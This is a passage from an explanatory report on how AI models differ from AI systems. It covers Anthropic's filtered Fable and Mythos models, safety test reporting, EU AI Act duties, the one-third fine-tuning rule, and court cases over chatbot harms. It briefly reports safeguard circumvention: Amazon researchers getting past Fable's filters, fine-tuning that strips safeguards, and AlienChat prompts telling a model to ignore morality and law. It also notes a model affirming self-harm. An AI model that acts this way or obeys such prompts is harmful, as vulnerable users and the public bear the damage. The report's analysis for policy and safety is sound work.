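- As they acknowledge, 300 million tokens is not a large amount. They think good data may be the harder thing to obtain, since the biology documents and related tests cost more than $200,000 to make.
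- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies.
- A filtered model can still use information that somebody puts in its input, and none of the defences in the study survived the hardest test.

The fourth limit is that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still answer questions on it when the system around it retrieves the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave the knowledge out of the model, store it in a database, and give access only to users it trusts. The publisher of a downloadable model can't control access this way.

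Publishing the weights therefore makes tests of the model more important, but these tests are still incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the risk also depends on other people's aims and resources, so they expect that developers will need ways to monitor open models after release.

### One model, two sets of protections

A developer that doesn't release a model's weights can give the same model different protections for different customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. It kept the same basic split in September, when Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

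A test of one version says a great deal about the other as long as no filter takes effect. Anthropic describes the two as effectively equal in sessions without a switch to Opus 4.8. When there are switches, Fable's score on a set of tasks should be roughly a mixture:

s(Fable) ≈ (1 − f) · s(Mythos) + f · s(Opus)

Here, s is a score and f is the share of tasks that the filters pass to Opus. If Mythos scored 80 and Opus 60, Fable would score 79 when f is 5% and 70 when f is 50%.

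On cybersecurity tests, f was close to 1. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5, reasoning that its filters took effect so consistently that it would perform like Opus. This is probably right, but it is an inference. The mixture also leaves out the work the stronger model does before the filters take effect. On another test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. When Anthropic set the filters to block requests instead of passing them on, Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tasks, though nobody in those runs was trying to evade the filters.

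The inference is weaker if the prompt also changes. Anthropic simulated long conversations about self-harm and child safety, and counted how many had only appropriate replies. It tested each model through the API without a system prompt, then again with the prompt from its app, Claude.ai.

| Subject and model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Self-harm, Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
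| Self-harm, Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Child safety, Fable 5 | 88% | 96% |
| Child safety, Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% |

On self-harm, Fable 5 scored lowest of the three models without the app's prompt and highest with it. The margins of error are wide (14 points either way for Fable's 58% without the prompt), so the ranking is uncertain, but Fable's 38-point gain is too large to be chance. Mythos 5 scored 54% without a prompt, which is consistent with Fable and Mythos having the same weights. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on child safety with the app's prompt than without it.

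A software firm that builds on the API doesn't get the Claude.ai prompt, so the 58% is the closer guide to how its refund assistant would respond to a bereaved and desperate customer. A firm that read only the 96% could expect too much. Anthropic urges developers to add comparable instructions. Anthropic updated the app's prompt to deal with failings its reviewers had found, so the prompt may help less in situations they didn't consider. Instructions did less to correct one failing, in which the model affirmed self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic is considering changes to training.

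Protections can change while the product's name stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and then placed export controls on both versions on 12 June, three days after their launch. Anthropic suspended both for everyone. It maintains that weaker models could do everything the technique exposed. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, tested both the old and the new safeguards. A tester who had measured needless blocks in June would have had to repeat the work in July. Anthropic changed the limits again in Fable 5.1, designing its filters to let users look for vulnerabilities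 in source code.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a model card or a system card. OpenAI uses the newer name, "system card", and Anthropic has used it since February 2025. The name suits the products they now sell. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though that card also covers product filters.

The name is therefore a poor guide to what a developer tested. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains results for both the model and the product. Its cybersecurity scores are for Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, because Anthropic wanted to know what the underlying model could do. Its main tests of deception and other misbehaviour also used the bare model. Anthropic added a smaller set of about 440 investigations, focused on misuse, of Fable 5 with the filters on. In over half of them, at least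 one request went to Opus. Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse than the other models in that comparison, but Opus and the filters both contributed to that result.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the two kinds of test separate. If a filter blocks a request, the tester can't see how the model would have responded, and a weakness in the model could go unnoticed until the filter failed. The card identifies which version each test used, which is more useful to a reader than the wording of its title.

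### What to check in a test report

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives advice to outside testers. It advises them to define what they are measuring before they start, because that definition limits what they can conclude. It also says that testers who adjust prompts to get better results should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

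The advice on realism fits the refund assistant closely. When a product deals with customers, the test prompts, conversation style and task difficulty should resemble actual use. But a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to each model, because a badly suited prompt reveals little of the model's ability. Using the same prompt for every model is fairer for some purposes and misleading for others, so a report has to state the purpose of the test. The network's advice does not cover tests of safeguards or agents.

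NIST has divided its work in a similar way. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on testing language models, with comments due by March 2026. The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) followed in August, with a draft method for organisations to test whole systems against their own goals. Neither draft is binding.

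The table lists what a reader should look for in any report of a safety test, with examples from Anthropic's card.

| Check | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Developers test early copies as well as the released one | Many of the biology tests used an earlier, helpful-only copy, which Anthropic did not compare directly with the final one |
| Prompt | Instructions can change how safe the replies are | Fable 5's 58% and 96% on self-harm |
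| Tools and harness | They affect what the model can do and how it fails | One cybersecurity test used its creators' standard harness, not one built for Claude |
| Effort setting | More thinking can raise or lower a score | Anthropic corrected its card after launch because Fable 5 had done best on one test at high effort, not maximum |
| Filters | They may block or reroute the request | A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts to get past the filters, but on Opus 4.8 with similar protections, not on Fable 5 |

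The UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own tests of Mythos 5 is a good example to follow. It states that the institute tested a pre-release copy at a temperature of 1.0, with the "xhigh" effort setting and full access to the model's reasoning. The institute used the released versions of the other models in the comparison. It also warned that the hours its staff spent testing Fable 5's safeguards did not measure how strong those safeguards were compared with others.

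The laboratory can't complete this table for the refund assistant. The software firm chooses the prompt, tools, effort setting and most of the filters, and can change any of them after the laboratory has published its card.

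## How does the law divide duties between model makers and system makers?

The European Union's AI Act gives one set of duties to companies that supply general-purpose AI models and another to companies that supply or use AI systems. No other law relies as heavily on this distinction. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It applies directly in every member state and also covers companies elsewhere that sell into the EU.

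### Models and systems in the Act

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. One difference is that the system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different systems. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. But the Act doesn't define "AI model", and Sun and colleagues found the same gap in other texts.

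ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* comes nearest to a definition, with its statement that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

Under Recital 97, a file of weights is not a system. The laboratory's API is harder to classify because the service also has an interface and seems to fit the definition of a system. But the recital lists APIs, along with downloads and physical copies, among the ways to place a *model* on the market, so the laboratory counts as a model provider when it sells access to the software firm.

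"A wide range of tasks" is also hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely mainly on training compute, the amount of arithmetic a developer used to train the model. A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Engineers often estimate training compute with the formula

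C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities could be.

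The AI Act places few duties specifically on makers of models that are not general-purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act covers providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models. If the software firm buys a small classifier to screen customers' messages, the company that trained the classifier will usually have no duties as a model maker.

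### What the three companies owe

The laboratory has the most duties that already apply. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties
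- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The software firm benefits most from the second duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information the laboratory provides must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. The laboratory must offer this information without waiting for the firm to request it, but may protect its trade secrets. The firm should therefore learn roughly what the model can do, though probably not how the laboratory weighted its reward signals.

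A laboratory that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and details of the architecture and use, is exempt from both documentation duties. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, with effects that can spread widely through the products built on them.

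The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on against theft and misuse. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk.

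The software firm is the provider of an AI system. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, such as safety components of medical devices or tools for screening job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, use suitable data, and complete an assessment showing that the system meets the rules. A refund assistant is unlikely to be high-risk.

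McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, a law firm's briefing, lists customer service chatbots among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. The provider still has to design such a system so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it is obvious if a reasonably informed and observant person would realise it. The safe course is to put a label at the top of the chat window.

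The travel company is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its business. Article 50 gives deployers narrower duties. For example, the travel company would have to tell callers if it used software to recognise emotions from their voices, and label a deepfake in its advertising. The travel company and the software firm must also both take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

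| Company | Role in the Act | Main duties for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, information for the software firm, copyright policy and training summary, plus risk duties if the model has systemic risk |
| Software firm | Provider of an AI system | Tell customers they are dealing with AI, mark generated content and support staff's AI knowledge |
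| Travel company | Deployer | Support staff's AI knowledge and disclose particular uses, such as emotion recognition |

The travel company's branding complicates this table. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the travel company ordered a custom-built assistant and gave it the company's name, it would probably be the provider. If it bought a finished product and only changed the logo, the software firm seems more likely to be the provider. The contract and the product's history may matter more here than what customers can see.

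A company that makes both the model and the system has both sets of duties. OpenAI, for instance, can't avoid the duties for models by offering a model only inside ChatGPT, because the Commission counts building a model into a chatbot available in the EU as placing the model on the market. ChatGPT is also probably what the Act calls a general-purpose AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 100* uses that term for a system that can serve a variety of purposes because of the general-purpose model inside it. An assistant that handles only refunds probably isn't one, even if it runs on the same model.

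### Duties that depend on another company

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' outputs in a form that software can detect. The duty covers text as well as images, with exceptions for outputs such as source code and very short strings of characters. For the refund assistant, the duty falls on the software firm.

The software firm may be badly placed to mark the text. A common method is to adjust the choice of tokens slightly so that a detector can later find a statistical pattern. That choice happens on the laboratory's computers, and the firm receives only the finished text. The firm could attach a label to each message, but the label would be lost if a customer copied the words elsewhere.

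William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, another law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission encourages model providers to build marking into their models to help downstream companies. But Article 50 doesn't formally require model providers to do this. A software firm that needs the feature has to choose a provider that offers it or negotiate for it.

The software firm can complain to the European Commission if the laboratory breaks the rules for models, for example by withholding the required documentation. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened in July 2026 for companies that have built a system on someone else's model. Complaints must give reasons and sufficient information. The complainant can't be anonymous, which could deter a small firm whose whole product depends on the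 laboratory. The travel company can't use this channel unless it counts as the system's provider.

The Act's few roles also simplify the market. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than these roles. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four kinds of company: those that provide foundation models (large general-purpose models), those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products, and those that deploy the products. The Act has no separate role for fine-tuners, so a company that changes a model either becomes a model provider or has none of a model provider's duties.

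### When a company takes over a role

Suppose the travel company starts using the refund assistant to rank applicants for cabin crew jobs. This changes the assistant's purpose to one that the Act classes as high-risk, even though the company hasn't changed the model or the software. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of that provider's duties.

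A company also becomes the provider of an already high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it in a way that leaves it high-risk. After a change of name, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract. The rule about names covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't determine who provides the ordinary refund assistant.

The software firm would stop being the provider of the recruitment version, but it would still have to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing. A firm can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many firms will probably add this ban to their terms, since doing so takes little effort. A travel company that ignored the ban would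 have to meet the high-risk duties without a right to the firm's help.

The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The amendments added AI models to the list of parts, which originally covered systems, tools, services, components and processes. A model is plainly a component in the ordinary sense, but a laboratory might have argued that the original list did not cover models. Breaking these duties of cooperation can now lead to a fine.

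A company can also become a model provider without training anything. Suppose an American laboratory sells the software firm access to its model outside the EU and clearly forbids anyone to use the model in the EU. If the firm still sells the refund assistant there, the Commission would regard the firm as the model's provider, and the firm would have to document a model whose inner workings it had never seen. If the laboratory had not clearly excluded the EU, it would be the provider, even if it had never sold anything there itself.

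### The one-third rule

The Act allows for the possibility that fine-tuning turns one model into another, but doesn't specify when the company responsible becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the Commission answers that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it uses compute:

C(modification) > ⅓ · C(original)

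Suppose the laboratory trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. By the formula above, this took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The software firm then fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old refund conversations of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. This fine-tuning processes 300 million tokens and takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.0006% of the original compute.

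To cross the threshold, the firm would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens, the equivalent of eight billion refund conversations. If the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, so the threshold is roughly a third of the number of tokens used in the original training.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same data takes more compute to process with a large model than with a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore treat two firms differently for processing the same data with models of different sizes.

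The software firm has to use a fixed number if it can't find out or estimate how much compute the laboratory used. That number is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the firm knows it | Threshold if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴, no systemic risk | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
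| 3 × 10²⁵, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁷, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A laboratory that keeps its figures secret can therefore lower the threshold for its customers, by a factor of 100 in the last row. This is unlikely to affect the software firm, whose fine-tuning is far below all of these numbers, but it could matter to a company that continues training a leading model on a large scale.

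It can also be unclear who modified the model. If the software firm orders fine-tuning through the laboratory's API, the laboratory still holds the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified it.

A firm that does cross the threshold has narrower duties than the original provider. It has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new model is presumed to have it too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

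System prompts, retrieved documents and tools use no training compute, so they can't trigger the rule however much they change the assistant. The software firm therefore doesn't become a model provider by instructing the assistant to be generous with refunds.

### Is compute the right test?

The obvious objection to the one-third threshold is that a modification using little compute can have large effects. In their experiments with filtered training data, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 550 billion tokens, a third of which would be about 183 billion. Safeguards that developers had added after training failed with less than 30 million tokens of further training on risky biology. A modification more than 6,000 times smaller than the threshold could therefore undo a protection that the original developer had relied on. These models were small, and by the formula above their training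 took only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so they might not have counted as general-purpose. But nothing suggests that removing safeguards from a larger model takes close to a third of its training compute.

The Commission admits that few modifications may now meet the criterion and says it is mainly meant for the future, when companies may spend more on modifying models. It also justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller changes. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights knows that people will try to remove the safeguards, so it is reasonable to ask the laboratory to plan for that before release.

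This division of duties works less well once a model's weights are released. If someone downloads the weights, cheaply removes the safeguards and publishes the result, the laboratory can't recall it. The person who changed the model may have no duties under the AI Act as a model provider, and none as a system provider either if they publish only the weights. Other laws may still apply, but the Act's duties would then not cover the one party that chose to make the model more dangerous.

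One way to close this gap is to keep the compute threshold and add a second test. *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning*, by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, proposes requiring a company to also consider whether its modification introduces new risks or increases existing ones. This would catch modifications that remove safeguards using little compute. But it would also make many small firms assess their own risks before they knew which rules applied to them, and careless firms would be the most likely to conclude that they had nothing to report.

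In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models Based on Behavioural Changes*, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing how the original and modified models behave. This is a more direct measure than compute of what the Commission says it cares about. But it is hard to choose the tests and decide how large a difference counts. A fine-tuned refund model might differ from the original in many harmless ways, such as tone and length, while a dangerous change might appear in only a few answers. The firm would also learn the result only after training, whereas it can estimate compute beforehand.

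For most companies, the one-third rule is easy to apply and gives the right answer, since treating every firm that fine-tunes a chatbot as the maker of a new general-purpose model would make little sense. A narrow additional test for removing safeguards would cover the worst cases without including all the others. The guidelines may leave room for such a test, because the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion" for significant change, although the Commission's FAQ presents it more like a fixed rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

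### The 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The amendments changed who supervises AI systems. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, already supervised general-purpose models. It now also has exclusive responsibility for a system built on such a model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both. There are four exceptions, in which national authorities remain in charge:

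- systems related to products under the EU safety laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems from law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The EU's data protection supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

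OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models inside it, so the AI Office supervises both. For the refund assistant, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model, and a national authority supervises the software firm's system. If the laboratory bought the software firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the assistant, even if its code stayed the same. A national authority would still supervise the travel company, because neither the laboratory nor the software firm owns it.

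Supervision depends on ownership. The Parliament and the Council justify this on grounds of coherence, because the Commission already has sole charge of the models. When one group makes both the model and the system, a single regulator can examine the whole product, and the company can't blame a fault on a part that another authority inspects. But two nearly identical assistants may face different regulators, who may interpret the same rules differently. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office can ask the AI Office to act, and must receive a reply within four months. The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and impose fines.

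The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
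| Marking of outputs, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

For now, the law is stricter with model makers than with the makers of high-risk systems. The laboratory already has to supply information that will help a recruitment firm meet its duties, but most of the firm's duties won't apply until the end of 2027.

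High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Parliament and the Council explain that the exemption covers later copies of the same "type and model" of system. Here "model" means a product line, as with cars, not a trained network. The amendments don't specify whether replacing the language model inside a recruitment tool would be a significant change. It probably should be, since a new model can change the tool's behaviour so much. In that case, a laboratory that retired an old model could end its customers' exemptions by forcing them to replace it.

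A new ban shows that a rule about systems can still affect the model. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited placing on the market an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban applies if this is the system's purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The Parliament and the Council list suitable safeguards of two kinds: changes to the model, through cleaning its training data and training it to refuse, and measures in the surrounding system, such as filters and limits on use. A system provider who buys its model from someone else can rely on either kind, as long as the safeguards are adequate overall.

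### What other laws regulate

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly regulate the developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Their threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times its indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

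China began by regulating services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, and exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider can offer its service through an API, so the measures may cover a laboratory as well as the company that runs the chatbot. Whether they cover the laboratory depends on the service it offers, not on how much compute it used.

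The United States had no federal law of this kind in December 2026, but Congress was considering three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

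| Law or proposal | Main object | Which company in the refund example it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models and AI systems | All three, with different duties |
| California and New York | Frontier models | The laboratory, if its model is large enough |
| China's 2023 measures | Generative services for the public | Whoever provides the service, which may include the laboratory |
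| US federal proposals | Advanced models | The laboratory, if its model is advanced enough |

A law that covers only frontier models is simpler to apply, because a regulator has to watch only a few large companies and seldom needs to decide where a model ends and a system begins. But if a booking tool shows one customer another's travel plans, such a law leaves the problem to other areas of law, such as privacy and consumer protection. The EU's approach covers more of the ways an assistant can go wrong, but the companies involved must first work out who holds which role.

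## Who is responsible when a system causes harm?

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not anything goes wrong. When a system harms someone, a court may have to decide who pays, who must change their product or, in a criminal case, who goes to prison. The OECD left these questions to each country when it wrote its definition, and courts have mostly dealt with them without defining an AI model. They tend to ask who controlled the part that caused the harm and who could have foreseen the harm.

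Sun and colleagues think the line between model and system matters in law only as far as it tracks who had control and who could foresee the harm. But these can be different companies. Suppose a customer tells the refund assistant that she is too ill to fly, and it advises her to stop taking her heart medicine so that she can travel. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital. The laboratory controls the parameters that made this answer likely, and its tests may have shown that the model sometimes gives bad medical advice. The software firm can't change the parameters, but it could have foreseen that people who cancel trips are often ill, and it could have added a filter for medical questions.

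### The AlienChat case

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app for young people who wanted intimate conversation and emotional support. Its two developers began work in May 2023 and didn't train their own model. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they connected the app to language models from outside China without the security assessment and registration that Chinese law requires.

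Police arrested both developers in April 2024 after a user reported the app. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken about 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000) in fees. The police sampled the chats of 150 paying users, which contained 12,495 segments. The segments they classified as obscene numbered 3,618, or 29%, and came from 141 of the 150 users.

In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other a year and a half.

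The developers had argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the language model, and that their app merely gave people access to it. They also said they had changed the system to make conversations livelier and more emotional, with no pornographic purpose. The court looked at what the developers had built around the model. Their system prompts included the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". They promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. They reviewed the characters' backgrounds but not the messages between users and the app.

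The developers were right that the model must have been able to write such text, since no prompt could have produced it otherwise. But every other customer of that model had access to the same ability. The prompts help explain why this app produced explicit text on such a scale, and they are evidence of what the developers intended, which matters a great deal in a criminal trial. Sun and colleagues reach the same result with their own definitions, because the developers changed the system but not the model. The researchers think the definitions are mainly useful for helping a court separate harm that comes from deployment choices from harm that comes from a model's hidden tendencies.

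The appeal turned largely on causation. Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, asked the court to hear AI experts and to allow experiments on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. An experiment was a good idea, but "necessarily" is too strict a standard for software that picks its words partly at random. A prompt can cause most of an app's explicit replies without producing one every time. A better measure is the share of explicit replies that would disappear without the disputed lines:

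share due to the prompt = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of explicit replies with the lines and p₀ is the rate without them. If p₁ is 29%, as in the police sample, the lines would account for 93% of the explicit replies if p₀ were 2%, and 31% if p₀ were 20%. To measure p₀, experts would have to send the same user messages to the same version of the model without the lines, and a model from 2023 may no longer be available.

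The defence also cited testimony from some users that they had actively led the chatbot towards sex. It argued that the harm to society was limited because the chats were private. The first court accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the usual features of dissemination, but still considered the harm serious because of the amount of material, the number of paying members and the money involved.

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held hearings in January and May 2026 and gave its final judgment on 3 December. It kept both developers' sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. 刘 (2026) reports in the *Beijing News* article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the authorities had disagreed about the offence since the investigation began. The table traces the case of one of the two developers.

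| Stage | Suspected or charged offence |
|---|---|
| Police detention | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Approval of the arrest | Producing and disseminating it, and illegal use of information networks |
| Police referral to prosecutors | Producing it, and illegal use of information networks |
| Indictment | Disseminating it |
| First judgment | Producing it |
| Appeal judgment | Producing and disseminating it |

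The choice between "producing" and "disseminating" matters because it determines whose content this was. "Disseminating" fits a business that passes on what somebody else has made, while "producing" treats the developers as the makers of text that another company's model computed in reply to a user's message. The first court relied partly on China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which give the provider of a service a producer's responsibility for the content the service generates. On that reasoning, the boundary between the model and the rest of the system makes little difference, because whoever offers the service is responsible for its output.

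*国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), a report in the Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报 based on an interview with Zhou, describes the new offence as a slight adjustment. News reports on the day of the judgment gave the verdict but not the court's reasons, so it is still unclear how much influence over a model's output makes someone the producer of that output.

### When the user gives the order

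A second Chinese court did explain its reasoning on this point. *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), an article in 法治日报 (*Legal Daily*), describes the case, which was heard in Yuyao, Zhejiang province. Six people, led by a former AI programmer at a large games company, built a service where customers picked a character, exchanged sexual messages and spent credits on pictures. It generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but earned only about $24,000. Examiners classed more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 still images as obscene.

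The defendants argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had set up in advance, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It found a direct causal link between the defendants' conduct and the images. It sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

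One of the judges said the group had "trained" a general tool to become a criminal one, and the first AlienChat court used the same word. Rewriting system prompts and character descriptions is not training in the technical sense. The loose usage didn't matter in Yuyao, where the argument depended on control over the output. It could confuse a case where somebody else had fine-tuned the model and the court had to decide whether the fine-tuning or the rewritten prompts mattered.

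The judge also warned against sentencing by volume alone. Making 370,000 pictures by hand takes a very different effort from having software generate them on request, so she suggested discounting numbers that mainly reflect the technology. *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑* (张, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court confirmed in an opinion of 7 September 2026 that people who use AI to make, sell or spread obscene material can be prosecuted.

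Control and foresight were fairly easy to judge in both cases, because the developers had deliberately worked around the model's protections. Courts have a harder job when nobody intended the harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability law covers injuries from defective goods. Its main advantage for an injured person is that, in many claims, they only have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless.

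Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had used Character.AI, the company's app for talking to invented characters, and had allegedly become obsessed with it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Garcia argued that the chatbot was a badly designed consumer product. The company replied that product liability rules did not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good.

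On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. The surviving claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability, but she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's account is true and considers only whether it would justify a claim. She therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

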